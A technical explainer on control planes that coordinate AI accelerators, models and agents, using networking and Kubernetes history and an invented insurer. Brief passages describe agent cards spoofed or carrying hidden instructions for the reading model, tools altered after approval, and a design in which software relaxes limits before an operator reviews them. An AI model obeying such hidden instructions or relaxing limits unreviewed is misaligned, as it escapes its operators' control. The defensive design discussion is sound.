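# Control planes for coordinating heterogeneous AI and computing resources

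## What a control plane is and what it has to coordinate

A control plane is the part of a computing system that decides and records what should run, where, by whose authority and within which limits. The data plane does the work. For an organisation that uses AI, the data plane consists of accelerators (chips built for AI computation, such as GPUs and TPUs), the models that run on them, and agents (programs in which a model chooses the next steps and carries them out through tools such as a mailbox or a database). An organisation often buys these from several suppliers, each with its own interfaces, prices and contract terms.

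Both terms come from computer networking, where engineers have argued about the split for more than twenty years. Several of their arguments also apply to AI.

### From routers to cluster managers

A router has to work out which way each packet of data should go and then forward it. In *Software-Defined Networking (SDN)* (Haleplidis, Pentikousis and colleagues, 2015), the control plane makes the routing decisions and sends them to the devices, while the forwarding plane, also called the data plane, handles the packets. A third plane, the management plane, monitors, configures and maintains the devices. The control plane works on a scale of milliseconds, and the management plane works on a scale of minutes to days. By these definitions, much of what AI vendors sell as a control plane is a management plane.

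According to Feamster, Rexford and Zegura in *The Road to SDN*, telephone networks separated control from data early on, but Internet routers did not. Each router ran its own control software, tightly coupled to its forwarding, and operators struggled to debug configurations or predict routes. In the early 2000s, researchers and network operators began to move routing decisions onto ordinary servers with a view of the whole network. The major router makers did not adopt ForCES, a standard interface for this purpose, and had little reason to, since an open interface could let in new competitors. The Routing Control Platform worked without such an interface by sending its decisions through a routing protocol that existing routers supported.

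OpenFlow, which university researchers proposed in 2008, required less of switch vendors, who did not have to reveal the insides of their products. Most switches already contained a flow table, a list of rules for handling traffic. In *OpenFlow*, McKeown, Anderson and colleagues identified a set of functions that many of these tables shared, although every vendor's table was different. An OpenFlow rule consists of a pattern that picks out certain packets, an action, and counters. The basic actions are to forward the packets, send them to a remote program called the controller, or drop them. The controller writes the rules over a secure channel. Typically, the switch sends the first packet of a new flow to the controller, which chooses a route and writes a rule into every switch along it. The switches then apply the rule to later packets at full hardware speed. Engineers call this arrangement,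 in which one control program directs many devices, software-defined networking (SDN).

Google used central control on B4, the private network between its data centres. Links on such networks usually run at 30 to 40% of capacity, to leave room for failures. Jain, Kumar and colleagues report in *B4* that links averaged 70% under central control. Conditions were unusually favourable, because Google controlled the applications and servers at both ends, had at most a few dozen sites to connect, and built its own switches when no existing product allowed the control it wanted. A company that rents chips and buys models from others has none of these advantages and should not expect a similar gain.

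An SDN controller can fail while the devices under it keep running, and critics raised this as an objection. Feamster and colleagues answer that the same was already true inside ordinary routers once vendors had moved forwarding into separate hardware. The concern was still fair, because in the basic SDN model, according to Haleplidis and colleagues, a switch that loses its controller cannot serve the flow until the connection returns. Google kept what Jain and colleagues call a "big red button", which turned off central traffic engineering and returned the network to shortest-path routing.

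Cluster managers apply the same split to servers. The best-known is Kubernetes, which Google released as open source in 2014 after a decade of running similar systems internally. It manages containers, which are applications packaged with the files they need. According to the Kubernetes documentation, its control plane consists of an interface called the API server, a store for the cluster's records, a scheduler that assigns work to machines, and a set of controllers. Each worker machine runs a program called the kubelet, which keeps its assigned containers running. *Borg, Omega, and Kubernetes*, an article by Google engineers, explains that every Kubernetes component must go through the API server to reach the store, whereas trusted components in Omega, an earlier system, could reach it directly. This matters for oversight because the API server applies validation and policy to each change.

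### The reconciliation loop

Kubernetes controllers all use a reconciliation loop. The Kubernetes documentation page *Controllers* compares this loop to a thermostat, which turns the heating on or off until the room reaches the temperature someone has set.

This and every later worked example uses an invented insurer, Fennick Mutual. It owns 100 type X accelerators, which it keeps in its own hall, and rents 100 of type Y from a cloud provider. It runs model A itself and buys access to models B and C through APIs, so its programs send requests for those two to the suppliers' servers. It also uses 40 agents from three suppliers. Suppose model A runs as 12 copies on four X chips each, which takes 48 chips, while a training job uses another 48 and the remaining four are idle. Then a machine with four chips fails, which stops one copy of model A.

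1. **Declare.** An operator has recorded the wanted state: 12 copies of model A. Kubernetes keeps this in a field called the spec.
2. **Observe.** A controller counts the copies that are running and finds 11. The observed state goes into a separate field, the status.
3. **Compare.** One copy is missing.
4. **Act.** The controller asks the API server for one more copy. It starts nothing itself. The scheduler assigns the new copy to the machine with the four idle chips, and the kubelet on that machine starts it.
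5. **Repeat.** The next count gives 12, and the controller does nothing until the count changes again.

If the controller crashes halfway through, its replacement can count the existing copies and continue without any record of what the old one was doing. *Borg, Omega, and Kubernetes* attributes this robustness to basing every action on observation rather than on a position in a planned sequence. The article also favours many small control loops over one central program, which is easier to build at first but tends to become brittle. For instance, an autoscaler only changes the wanted number of copies, and another controller creates or removes them.

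The loop does not guarantee that the system will reach the wanted state. If a second machine with a copy of model A fails, Fennick has no idle X chips left, so the count stays at 11 however often the controller retries. Kubernetes is designed to allow for clusters that may never reach a stable state. For the rented Y chips, the controller can only send a request to the cloud provider's own control plane, and the provider may have no chips available.

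The loop also suits only conditions that a controller can measure and correct, such as "twelve copies are running." If a controller repeats a claim payment because the confirmation was lost, it may pay the customer twice, which the loop cannot undo. A control plane for agents therefore needs checks before an action as well as a loop that corrects errors afterwards.

### Compute, models and agents

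Fennick's control plane must coordinate three layers of resources. Suppliers differ within each layer and in other ways between layers.

| | Compute | Models | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Performance** | Speed on a given workload, memory per chip, bandwidth between chips | Quality on the buyer's own tasks, response time, longest input | Share of tasks finished correctly, time and cost per task |
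| **Interfaces** | Drivers and compilers; software for X may need porting to Y | Format of requests, of tool calls and of errors | Login method, protocol for reaching tools, format of logs |
| **Prices** | Purchase and electricity for owned chips, an hourly rate for rented ones | Hardware costs for the in-house model, a price per token (a fragment of a word) for the others | Per user, per task or per month, sometimes with model costs on top |
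| **Terms** | Length of the reservation; whether the provider may take capacity back | Rate limits, retention of data, notice before a version retires | Liability for errors; who may update the agent, and when |
| **What the buyer can see** | In its own hall, everything down to the hardware; in a cloud, what the provider exposes | In-house, the weights and every request; through an API, requests, answers and the bill | On its own machines, processes and network traffic; on the supplier's, the results and whatever logs the contract provides |

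OpenFlow could put different switches under one controller because they already had a set of functions in common. AI resources have less in common. Two types of accelerator can each run a job for an hour, but one may get more done in that time, and the ratio changes with the job. Models all take and return text, but the same prompt can produce a good answer from one and a poor answer from another. Agents have the least in common, since each supplier decides what its agent records and which instructions it accepts while running. A control plane that relies only on the shared functions will work with every supplier but leave each one's best features unused, while one that uses every special feature needs separate code to be written and maintained for each supplier.

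The last row of the table is the hardest to change. Fennick can measure performance itself and negotiate on price, but it cannot inspect a supplier's servers unless the supplier agrees. The ForCES episode suggests that suppliers will be slow to open interfaces that make them easier to replace.

### What each component can stop

Many companies already have software that resembles a control plane. The products are easiest to tell apart by what each one can stop.

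A monitoring tool collects measurements and logs and raises alerts, but it doesn't stop anything itself. A person or another program has to act on the alert, and by then an agent may already have sent an email that should have been blocked. The Kubernetes documentation lists monitoring and logging as add-ons, separate from the control plane.

A gateway is a service that requests to models or tools pass through, and it can refuse a request before it takes effect. It has no control over requests that take another route, such as calls that one of Fennick's agents makes to model B with its own key. It also cannot stop a training job that is already running.

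Kubernetes' *Overview* defines orchestration as running steps in a fixed order: first A, then B, then C. A workflow orchestrator can withhold step C if step B fails, but it cannot interrupt an agent in the middle of step B or affect agents outside the workflow. *Overview* also argues that Kubernetes removes the need for orchestration, because it should not matter how a system gets from A to C. That is right for copies of a model, but the order matters for an insurance claim, since somebody has to check the policy before the company pays.

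A control plane can end a job, take chips away from it, withdraw an agent's permissions and change the rules at the gateway. Each action needs a component to carry it out, such as the kubelet on a machine or an enforcement point (where the system can block a request before it takes effect). Fennick's control plane can only monitor the parts of the system that have no such component.

Vendors use the term more loosely than this. Feamster and colleagues noted the same habit in networking, where marketing departments attached "SDN" to older and unrelated ideas. The research firm Forrester, in *Announcing Our Evaluation Of The Agent Control Plane Market*, reserves "agent control plane" for software that inventories and governs agents from many vendors. This software sits outside the tools that build and run the agents, so that oversight still works when an agent behaves unpredictably. Forrester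 considers the existing products early, uneven and mostly tied to a single vendor's platform. *Control plane for agentic AI* (Albertson, 2026) describes a different use of the term by the start-up Seismora, whose planned networking technology would assign parts of an AI task to a phone, the network's edge or a cloud.

Microsoft introduced Microsoft Foundry Control Plane in preview in November 2025 (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Microsoft calls it a "unified management interface" for agents, models and tools. It offers an inventory, cost and health figures, quotas for model deployments, and guardrail policies with bulk correction of settings that violate them. Microsoft does not list allocating accelerators among competing jobs as one of its tasks. Some features are still in preview, without a service guarantee.

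Much of the product's ability to stop activity comes from a gateway. Microsoft requires one for the advanced governance features, and its guide to governing tools states that all governance functions depend on the gateway connection. The product automatically finds agents built in Foundry and in certain other Azure services. Customers must register agents that run elsewhere behind the gateway and give them a reachable endpoint, according to Microsoft's *Register and manage custom agents*. Administrators can then use Foundry to block new requests to such an agent. The block does not switch off a machine in another company's cloud, and an agent halfway through a task may continue unless its own calls to models and tools also pass through the gateway.

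Even within Microsoft's products, similar buttons do different things. Microsoft warns administrators that actions in Foundry Control Plane operate on the underlying Azure resources, so "Stop" takes away an agent's computing power. "Block" in the Microsoft 365 admin centre affects only whether users there can see the agent. An administrator who presses "Block" in an emergency could leave the agent running.

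### One request through all three layers

A Fennick customer sends in photographs of a dented van, and a claims agent from one of the three suppliers picks up the case.

The agent layer comes first. The agent sends its request to the gateway with proof of its identity. The control plane keeps a record of each of the 40 agents, listing its supplier, permitted tools and spending limit. This agent is allowed to handle motor claims and has money left in its budget, so the gateway lets the request through.

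The agent needs a model to read the photographs. The model router, which chooses a model for each request, applies Fennick's rules. The file contains the customer's address, and Fennick does not send personal data to outside APIs. The router therefore picks model A, although model B would have cost less that afternoon.

This request needs no new decision at the compute layer. Earlier decisions started the 12 copies of model A that are already running, and the copy with the shortest queue answers. A controller acts only if the queues grow. Suppose it raises the target from 12 copies to 14, which takes eight more X chips. The failed machine is back in service, so four chips are idle and one extra copy can start. To start the other, the control plane has to take chips from the training job or, if Fennick has a version of model A that runs on Y chips, use the rented ones.

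Model A estimates the repair at €2,400, and the agent submits a request to enter that sum in the claims system. Up to this point a mistake would have wasted some of Fennick's computing time, but this step changes the company's books. An enforcement point therefore holds the request while a policy engine, which applies the written rules, checks it. The agent has permission to enter sums of up to €5,000 on motor claims until the end of the month, so the entry goes through. The control plane records the agent, the model version, the machine and the rule that allowed the entry.

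If the file had contained no personal data, the router would have chosen model B, and Fennick would have a record of only the request, the answer and the charge. Fennick would not know which chips processed the request, or whether the supplier had changed the model since the day before, unless the supplier told it.

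## Deciding what the plane records and where decisions are made

A control plane can allocate, limit or stop only the resources it has records of. In the van claim, the gateway looked up the agent's budget, the router looked up where model A runs, and the scheduler looked up which chips were idle. An error in any of these entries would have led to a wrong decision, however good the rules were.

### What an entry has to contain

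Fennick's entries for one chip, one model and one agent might look like this. All values are invented.

| | An X chip | Model B | The claims agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Identity** | Serial number, machine, driver version | Supplier, exact version, API address | Supplier, version, login, responsible employee |
| **Declared abilities** | 80 GB of memory, links to three other chips | Text and images, longest input | Motor claims in English and German |
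| **Measured by Fennick** | Speed on model A and on the training job | Accuracy on 500 settled claims, response time | Share of 200 test claims handled correctly |
| **Limits** | In-house models and training only | No personal data, 600 requests a minute | €5,000 per entry, until the end of the month |
| **Latest state** | Running copy 7 of model A, at 14:02:10 | Answering, at 14:01:55 | Three open claims, at 14:02:08 |
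| **Way to stop it** | The kubelet ends the job | The gateway refuses requests | The gateway refuses its calls to models and tools |

Entries also need links to one another. When the supplier of model B announces that it will retire a version, Fennick has to find every agent that uses that version, and a plain list of agents would not show which ones do.

Any value that changes needs a source and a time. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) proposes a control design for AI data centres in which every reading is flagged as a fresh measurement, a forecast or a cautious substitute. The controller stops optimising when a critical value is too old. *CP2N2* (Fischer, Hariri and Otte, 2026) applies a similar rule to experimental hardware such as photonic circuits and living neural tissue, where an unknown state stays "unknown" in the record. Fennick should likewise mark a machine as "unknown"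 when it stops reporting. If the record still shows the machine as idle, the scheduler will keep sending it jobs.

### How Kubernetes describes devices

Kubernetes first handled accelerators through device plugins. A vendor's plugin on each machine reports how many devices the machine has under a name such as "example.com/gpu", and a job requests a number of them. According to Kubernetes' *KEP-4381* (2024), the design document for the newer method, this works well for devices that a single count can describe. But a job cannot use the count to request a chip with a certain amount of memory. Device plugins also cannot share one device between applications, and they cover only hardware attached to a particular machine.

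The newer method, Dynamic Resource Allocation (DRA), uses descriptions instead of counts:

1. The vendor's driver publishes a list of devices, called a ResourceSlice. Each device has attributes, such as its product name and driver version, and capacities, such as its memory.
2. An administrator or a driver defines categories of devices, called DeviceClasses.
3. A user writes a ResourceClaim, which names a category and adds conditions, for instance at least 40 GB of memory.
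4. The scheduler compares the claim with the published lists, chooses a device and a machine, and stores the choice in the claim.
5. The driver on that machine prepares the device, and the job starts.

A claim can also list alternatives in order of preference, as Kubernetes' *DRA API Objects* explains. Fennick could ask for one X chip or, failing that, two Y chips, provided the job's software runs on both.

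The core of DRA became stable in version 1.34, announced in September 2025 (Kubernetes, 2025). In version 1.37, released in September 2026, jobs that still request a plain count of devices can receive them through DRA without any change, so a company can switch gradually (Kubernetes, 2026). Administrators can also mark a single device as unfit for new jobs while the rest of the machine stays in use. Both features are stable, but requesting a snapshot of how many devices are available is still in alpha, the earliest stage of testing.

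Vendors often use different names for the same property. To place an accelerator and a network card close together inside a machine, the scheduler has to compare their positions, which one driver may publish as "numa" and another as "numaNode". Version 1.37 standardizes "numaNode". It also has an alpha feature, off by default, that lets users write their own translations between names. If a translation refers to an attribute that one candidate device lacks, the scheduler abandons the whole placement attempt instead of skipping that device.

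DRA does not make different chips interchangeable. *KEP-4381* explicitly rules out requests for "some kind of GPU", and users have to know which drivers and attributes they are dealing with. Fennick must itself work out how many Y chips replace one X chip for a given job.

The published lists can also be wrong. If a driver removes a device just as the scheduler assigns it, the job cannot start until the device returns, so Kubernetes requires drivers to check again before they prepare a device. An attacker who controls a machine could advertise more capacity than the machine has to attract sensitive jobs. Even in Fennick's own hall, the entry for a chip is a report from software on the machine. The driver overwrites manual edits to the entry, so Fennick has to keep its own measurements in a separate record.

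### How agents and tools describe themselves

Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol for handing tasks from one agent to another. Google published it in April 2025, and version 1.0 dates from March 2026, according to *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers (Ghumare, 2026). Each agent publishes an agent card, a small file at a fixed address on its supplier's domain. The card lists the agent's name, provider, version and skills, the optional features it supports, the addresses and protocols for reaching it, and how to log in.

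A card contains much less than Fennick's entry for an agent. A2A treats the other agent as opaque, so a client gets the card, a task number and the task's states, but not the agent's model or tools. A skill has a name, tags and examples but no defined meaning, so two suppliers could both list "motor claims" even if only one of their agents can handle commercial vans. Ghumare also notes that A2A has no standard registry, so a company with many agents has to build or buy its own index.

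Attackers can also copy a trusted card and change only the address, so that tasks go to their server. Or they can hide instructions in the description, which the client's model reads. A digital signature helps against the first attack because it shows whether the card has changed since the key holder signed it. Fennick still has to decide whether to trust the key holder, and a signature is not evidence that the agent has the skills listed on the card.

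The common standard for tools is the Model Context Protocol (MCP). On request, a tool server lists each tool's name, description, accepted inputs and optional annotations, such as whether the tool only reads data. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the July 2026 revision, allows the list to change over time and to depend on the caller's permissions. A server could therefore alter a tool after Fennick has approved it. Fennick should store the approved definition and hold back any tool whose current definition differs. It should also add its own identifier for the server to each tool's name, because names are unique only within one server and two servers may both offer a tool called "search".

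The revision requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Many servers provide no annotations. Model Context Protocol (2026) explains that clients should then assume that the tool can change or destroy data, that repeating a call may have further effects and that the tool interacts with outside systems. Clients vary in how strictly they follow these defaults, so one might ask an employee to approve every harmless look-up while another might allow a deletion without asking.

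Across all three layers, the buyer has to check a supplier's description by measuring performance. The supplier has an interest in a favourable description, and even an honest figure may come from different work than the buyer's. A chip can be slower than its specification suggests, and a supplier can change a model without changing its name. *Towards Semantic Internet of Everything in the Age of Agentic AI* (Fan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a registry of communication and AI functions that lists measured or estimated performance beside each interface. The proposed system also stores the results of earlier runs for use in later choices. Fennick can do this with little effort, since it already logs every request. It should mark suppliers' figures as declared and prefer its own results where it has enough of them.

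### One scheduler or several

Borg, the Google system that preceded Kubernetes, has one central controller, the Borgmaster, for each cluster, or "cell". The Borgmaster tracks every machine and job in its cell. In *Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg*, Verma, Pedrosa and colleagues (2015) report clusters of up to tens of thousands of machines, running hundreds of thousands of jobs. The median cell had about 10,000 machines, and they left open whether the central design would ever reach a practical limit. If the Borgmaster fails, running jobs continue, but nobody can start new ones until it recovers.

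A central scheduler can also be slow. In a talk on Omega, a later Google system, Schwarzkopf, Konwinski and colleagues (2013) described scheduling logic that took more than 60 seconds for some decisions while thousands of jobs and tasks were arriving. If one program makes all decisions in turn, an easy job waits behind a difficult one. Schwarzkopf and colleagues also argued that a single scheduler makes new features slow to introduce and would eventually limit the growth of clusters. The Borg paper, published two years later, reported that no such limit had yet been found.

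Some AI clusters still use central scheduling. *Kant* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheduler that the Chinese company ZTE built on Kubernetes for clusters of hundreds to tens of thousands of GPUs. One component manages the queues and another places jobs on chips, and operators can run several copies of the placement component when the load grows. The scheduler gives each customer a separate quota for each GPU model, because chips of different models do different amounts of work. Fennick likewise needs separate quotas for X and Y chips.

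Mesos, from the University of California, Berkeley, divides the decision into two levels. A central master offers free resources to several schedulers, each of which serves one kind of work and accepts or declines the offer. This keeps the master simple and lets a team write a new scheduler without changing the others. But each scheduler has information only about the resources it is offered and not, as *Omega* points out, about how busy the whole cluster is. Suppose Fennick's training scheduler needs eight chips and receives an offer of four. The offer doesn't show whether four more will be free in a minute or next week. If the scheduler holds the first four while it waits, nobody else can use them, and two schedulers that both do this can block each other indefinitely.

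Omega gives every scheduler a copy of the whole cluster's state. Each one chooses resources from its copy and tries to write its choice to the shared record. If another scheduler has already taken the same resources, the write fails, and the scheduler updates its copy and tries again. Engineers call this optimistic concurrency, because schedulers work in parallel, assuming conflicts will be rare. If Fennick's scheduler for model A and its training scheduler choose the same four idle chips, the first to write gets them.

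The method works as long as retries remain uncommon. In tests by Schwarzkopf and colleagues, 32 schedulers could still handle ten times Google's workload at the time. A scheduler that decides slowly has more conflicts because more of the cluster changes before it finishes. A scheduler that must place all parts of a large job at once also has more conflicts, because a conflict over one machine cancels the whole placement.

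Kubernetes kept Omega's shared record and conflict detection but removed direct access to the store, so several programs can decide what to do while the API server checks every decision.

Fennick needs decisions to be made in more than one place because it does not own everything it uses. Its size does not require several schedulers, since it has only 200 accelerators, far fewer than the number of machines in a single Borg cell.

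### Federation across clusters and suppliers

In a federation, each cluster or supplier keeps its own control plane, and a layer above them chooses which one receives a job. MultiKueue, part of a job-queueing project for Kubernetes, works this way across several clusters. A manager cluster offers a waiting job to the other clusters, the job runs in the first one that has room, and the manager withdraws the other offers. The manager keeps track of jobs and queues but leaves the choice of machine to each cluster, so the system can grow by adding clusters.

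If the manager fails, the clusters finish the jobs they have but receive no new ones. If the link to one cluster fails, the manager cannot check whether a job there is still running. After a time limit it puts the job back in the queue, so Fennick may run the job twice. Running a training job twice wastes computing time, and running a job that sends letters to customers twice may send some of them two letters.

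SkyPilot, an open-source tool that also began at Berkeley, runs jobs across cloud providers. It has a catalogue of chip types, regions and prices, and it requests the cheapest option that suits the job. If that provider has no chips free, SkyPilot tries the next one. The catalogue cannot show which request will succeed, because providers do not fully disclose their spare capacity.

A control plane can only send requests to an outside supplier. The cloud provider must keep its customers apart and balance their demands, so its own control plane assigns machines to customers. Fennick's login lets it request or give up a machine with Y chips, but not control the provider's hardware. The provider may refuse or delay the request or, if the contract allows, take chips back. Fennick has even less influence over models B and C. It can send prompts within a rate limit, but it cannot ask the supplier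 to move the model to other chips or to stop other customers' jobs to make room.

A request may also go unanswered. Suppose Fennick asks for eight more Y chips and the connection times out. The supplier may never have received the request, may still be working on it, or may have started the chips but had its reply lost. If Fennick asks again, it may pay for 16. Fischer and colleagues handle this by marking the state as unknown and checking with the supplier before doing anything else. They also attach a unique key to each request so that the supplier can recognise a repeat, which works only if the supplier's interface supports such keys.

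An operator may own its machines and still depend on a vendor to monitor or run them. Cruzes distinguishes legal sovereignty, which comes from ownership and jurisdiction, from operational sovereignty, the practical ability to observe, decide and act. If Fennick managed the chips in its own hall through a console on the vendor's servers, it would be sending requests there too.

### A quota held in two regions

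Federated planes need to share some records, and the links between them sometimes fail. Suppose 50 of Fennick's rented Y chips are in Dublin and 50 are in Frankfurt, and the claims department may use 60 of the 100. Each region has a copy of the count. The department is using 40 chips, 20 in each region, so both copies show 20 left under the quota. Then the link between the regions fails, and the department's Dublin team and Frankfurt team each ask for 15 more chips.

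If both regions approve, the department has 70 chips, ten more than its quota. If both refuse until the link returns, the department stays within its quota, but both teams have to wait even though it is entitled to 20 more chips.

No software can remove this choice. The CAP theorem, named for consistency, availability and partition tolerance, states that no system can guarantee both consistency and availability during a partition, which is a break in the network that stops messages between parts of the system. Eric Brewer proposed it in 2000, and Seth Gilbert and Nancy Lynch proved it in 2002. Consistency means that all copies behave like a single one, so a read always returns the latest completed write. Availability means that every request to a working machine eventually gets a proper answer. In the example, Frankfurt receives no messages from Dublin, so it cannot tell whether Dublin has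 granted its 15 chips. It has to answer without that information or wait.

Fennick can still choose who is refused chips. It could keep a third copy of the count in its own hall and require two of the three copies to agree before a grant. If only Dublin can still reach the hall, Dublin continues to grant chips and Frankfurt refuses. Etcd, the usual store for Kubernetes records, also requires a majority. Alternatively, Fennick could divide the remaining 20 chips equally between the regions. Each region could then grant up to ten on its own without breaking the quota, but neither could grant 15.

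The better choice depends on which mistake is worse. Ten extra chips for an hour cost some rent, and a controller can take them back afterwards, so Fennick might let both regions continue. It would be harder to recover the money if both regions paid the same claim, so a region should hold payments when it cannot check the shared record. Fennick has to decide this for each kind of record before the link fails.

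### One plane or several

In *Trustworthy Orchestration Artificial Intelligence by the Ten Criteria with Control-Plane Governance*, Kang, Yang and Amin (2025) argue for one central control plane to guide and check systems that combine several AI components. They propose ten criteria for such systems. The criteria require that authorised people can supervise or override critical decisions, that all components operate under machine-readable policies, and that a verifiable ledger records data flows, decisions and policy states. Other criteria require replaceable components, reversible updates and the referral of uncertain cases to people.

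Kang and colleagues argue that ethical guidelines and later audits cannot provide this oversight, so designers have to build it into the running system. They also argue that the criteria depend on one another. For example, people can govern a system only if it enforces their policies, and nobody can audit it without records. A single plane would give Fennick one place to apply its ban on sending personal data outside, and after an incident its staff could follow a claim through agent, model and chip without matching three sets of logs.

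The criteria depend on one another, which is a good reason to have common rules and a common record. It is a weaker reason to have one component make all the decisions, since several planes can apply the same rules and write to the same record. A buyer also can't fully enforce some of the criteria. One requires structured, validated messages for all interactions between modules. Fennick can impose that on requests at its gateway, but not on interactions inside a supplier's agent.

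Federation makes it easier to meet local needs. A branch in another country may have to keep its records there, and the team that trains models may want to change its scheduler without asking the claims department. A fault in one plane does less damage if the others can continue without it. Federation also divides power. With a single plane, the administrator, or anyone who steals the administrator's login, can cut off any department, read every record and change the rules for everyone.

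Separate control planes may apply different rules. If Fennick blocks an agent in one plane but forgets to block it in another, the agent can continue through the other plane. Small planes may also have fewer staff and weaker security, so dividing power among planes helps only if each one is adequately staffed and secured.

For a company like Fennick, a mixture seems best. It can write its rules once, keep one inventory and one record of actions, and let each location enforce the rules. If a location can't reach the centre, it should keep using the last rules it received and stop actions that need fresh information. The centre remains a target because anyone who controls the rules can control every location that accepts them, so Fennick could require a second person to approve rule changes.

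### AI models as controllers

The controllers described so far follow fixed instructions. Companies may also want an AI model to make some decisions, because people often state goals in terms that a fixed program cannot use, such as "use less electricity tonight without slowing down claims". A model can turn this into a plan, but it can also produce a plan that sounds reasonable and is wrong, or give a different answer to the same question the next day.

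Cruzes proposes a design for data centres in which no action reaches the equipment without a validation certificate. Separate agents for computing, power, cooling and optical networks propose actions. A coordination layer checks whether the proposals are compatible and obey all fixed limits. If so, a digital twin (a computer model of the site that the operator keeps up to date) simulates the result, then either issues a certificate or identifies the limit that the action would break. The certificate expires if the site's state changes before the action takes place. Language models only translate people's goals and explain decisions, and their suggestions go through the same checks.

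Suppose Fennick used this design and an agent proposed running two more copies of model A in a rack with eight idle chips. The twin finds that the cooling is sufficient and issues a certificate. If a fan fails before the copies start, the certificate is no longer valid, and the agent has to resubmit the proposal with the new cooling figures.

As an exception to this rule, if the twin is unavailable, the system may still carry out actions that an operator has classed as low-risk in advance, as long as they do not increase power use, move jobs or change network routes. If the agents lose contact with the coordination layer, they freeze their proposals at the last arrangement that satisfied all limits. This avoids conflicting actions, but a frozen arrangement can become unsafe, for instance if the cooling fails while the agents are disconnected.

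Cruzes is less clear about what happens when no plan satisfies every limit. In one passage, the system keeps its current arrangement and waits for an operator. In another, it moves some jobs to the least constrained site and logs the relaxed limit for the operator to review. The second approach gives the operator much less control, because the software relaxes the limit before anyone reviews it. Builders would have to choose between the two.

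A certificate is also reliable only if the twin matches the actual room. If Fennick replaced a cooling unit without updating the twin, the twin would approve actions based on the old unit. Cruzes calls this model drift and proposes constantly comparing predictions with measurements to detect it. The twin simulates only heat, power and networks, so it can predict that a rack will overheat but can't be used to decide whether an agent should pay a claim. Such actions need written rules and, in some cases, a person's approval.

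Some experimental evidence supports separating the planner from the checks. Fischer and colleagues had a language model make 160 decisions about the use of experimental hardware, while an independent component enforced the rules. The planner was inconsistent, but every action the system carried out was within the limits. The trials used simulated hardware, and the threat model excluded a compromised host or supplier and false readings from the equipment. Even if all 160 decisions had led to independent actions, finding no violations would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true violation rate of almost 2%. The stronger argument for the design is that the enforcing component follows fixed rules, which engineers can inspect and test directly.

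Fennick has little reason to use a model for routine control. The reconciliation loop already replaces missing copies of model A, using almost no compute and with the same result every time. Using a model for this would also create a circular dependency. If model A planned the use of the chips and its own copies stopped, nothing could restart them. A planner that runs on model B would stop whenever the supplier had an outage. Fennick can use a model to suggest plans, but its control plane should be able to keep existing jobs running without one.

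## Allocating computing power across unlike chips and suppliers

Once Fennick has measured how fast its jobs run on each type of chip, its scheduler must decide which jobs get which chips. Counting chips is a poor way to divide them, because the relative speed of two types changes with the job.

### Sharing two types of chip

Suppose all 200 of Fennick's chips are available for two classes of training job. Class A jobs train models on photographs of damage, and class B jobs train them on letters. The speeds in this example are invented.

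| | Units of work an hour on one X chip | Units of work an hour on one Y chip |
|---|---|---|
| **Photo jobs (class A)** | 4 | 1 |
| **Text jobs (class B)** | 2 | 1.5 |

If each class of job gets 50 chips of each type, the photo jobs do 250 units an hour (50 × 4 + 50 × 1) and the text jobs do 175 (50 × 2 + 50 × 1.5). If the photo jobs instead get 70 X chips and no Y chips, and the text jobs get the rest, the photo jobs do 280 units an hour (70 × 4) and the text jobs do 210 (30 × 2 + 100 × 1.5). Both classes gain without Fennick adding any chips, because photo jobs lose three quarters of their speed when they run on Y instead of X, while text jobs lose only a quarter.

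Narayanan, Santhanam and colleagues (2020), in *Heterogeneity-Aware Cluster Scheduling Policies for Deep Learning Workloads*, built a scheduler called Gavel around such differences. They found that one image model ran nearly ten times as fast on Nvidia's V100 GPU as on the older K80, while a game-playing model ran only twice as fast. Per dollar, a chip from the generation in between was often as good as the V100 or better. Gavel works out an allocation in four steps:

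1. It fills in a table, T, in which T(m, j) is the speed of job m on chip type j. It can measure these speeds while the jobs run.
2. It defines an unknown, F(m, j), as the fraction of time that job m should spend on type j. The job's average speed is the sum of T(m, j) × F(m, j) over all types.
3. It sets limits. No fraction may be negative, one job's fractions may add up to at most 1, and the jobs together may not use more chips of any type than the cluster has.
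4. A solver finds the fractions that best meet a chosen objective.

A fairness objective divides each job's speed by the speed it would have if it split its time equally among all the chips. The solver then makes the lowest of these ratios as high as possible. For Fennick, this gives the photo jobs about 73 X chips, and each class does about 17% more than under the equal split. Maximising total units would give the photo jobs all the X chips. They would do 400 units, while the text jobs would do 150, less than their 175 under the equal split. Fennick's managers have to choose the objective, since a unit of photo work may be worth more or less to the company than a unit of text work. Gavel can also minimise the time to finish a batch, or minimise cost while meeting deadlines. Most of these objectives lead to linear programs, which standard software solves quickly.

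The solution gives fractions, such as 60% of a job's time on a V100, which the scheduler has to turn into a timetable. Gavel does this in rounds, which lasted six minutes in the experiments. Before each round, it divides the share of a chip type that each job should have by the share it has had so far. A job that should have 60% and has had 50% scores 1.2, while one that should have 20% and has had 25% scores 0.8. Jobs with higher scores go first, and a job that misses a round has a higher score in the next. Without rounds, a job that needs eight chips could wait indefinitely while smaller jobs took every group of four that came free. A job that has to give up its chips saves a checkpoint, a copy of its progress, so that it can resume later.

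On a physical cluster, Gavel improved measures such as average completion time by up to 1.4 times compared with schedulers that ignore chip types. The often-quoted gain of 3.5 times comes from a simulation of a larger cluster.

This kind of sharing gives users a reason to misreport. Narayanan and colleagues cite a proof that no fair-sharing policy for interchangeable resources can simultaneously avoid waste, give every user at least the value of an equal share, and never reward false reports. If Fennick's text team understated its speed on Y chips, it might receive more X chips. Fennick should therefore use its own speed measurements instead of asking the teams.

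### Flexible jobs and rented chips

Gavel takes the number of chips per job as fixed, though many training jobs can run on either two chips or sixteen. Other schedulers adjusted the number but assumed all chips were alike. *Sia* (Jayaram Subramanya, Arfeen and colleagues, 2023) described a scheduler that chooses the type and number of chips together.

The choice requires many more speeds than Gavel's table holds, and testing every combination would waste chips. Sia tries each new job on a single chip of each type, which takes less than 20 seconds of chip time per type on average, and estimates the rest. If a job has run on several X chips but only one Y chip, Sia assumes that extra chips help equally on both types:

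speed on N Y chips ≈ speed on N X chips × (speed on one Y chip ÷ speed on one X chip)

This estimate would be too optimistic if the links between Y chips were slower. Once the job has run on several Y chips, Sia replaces it with measurements.

Restarting a job on different chips took 25 to 250 seconds for the models in Sia's tests. Before comparing a new allocation with the current one, Sia multiplies the expected speed of the new one by

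r = (T − N × S) ÷ (T + S)

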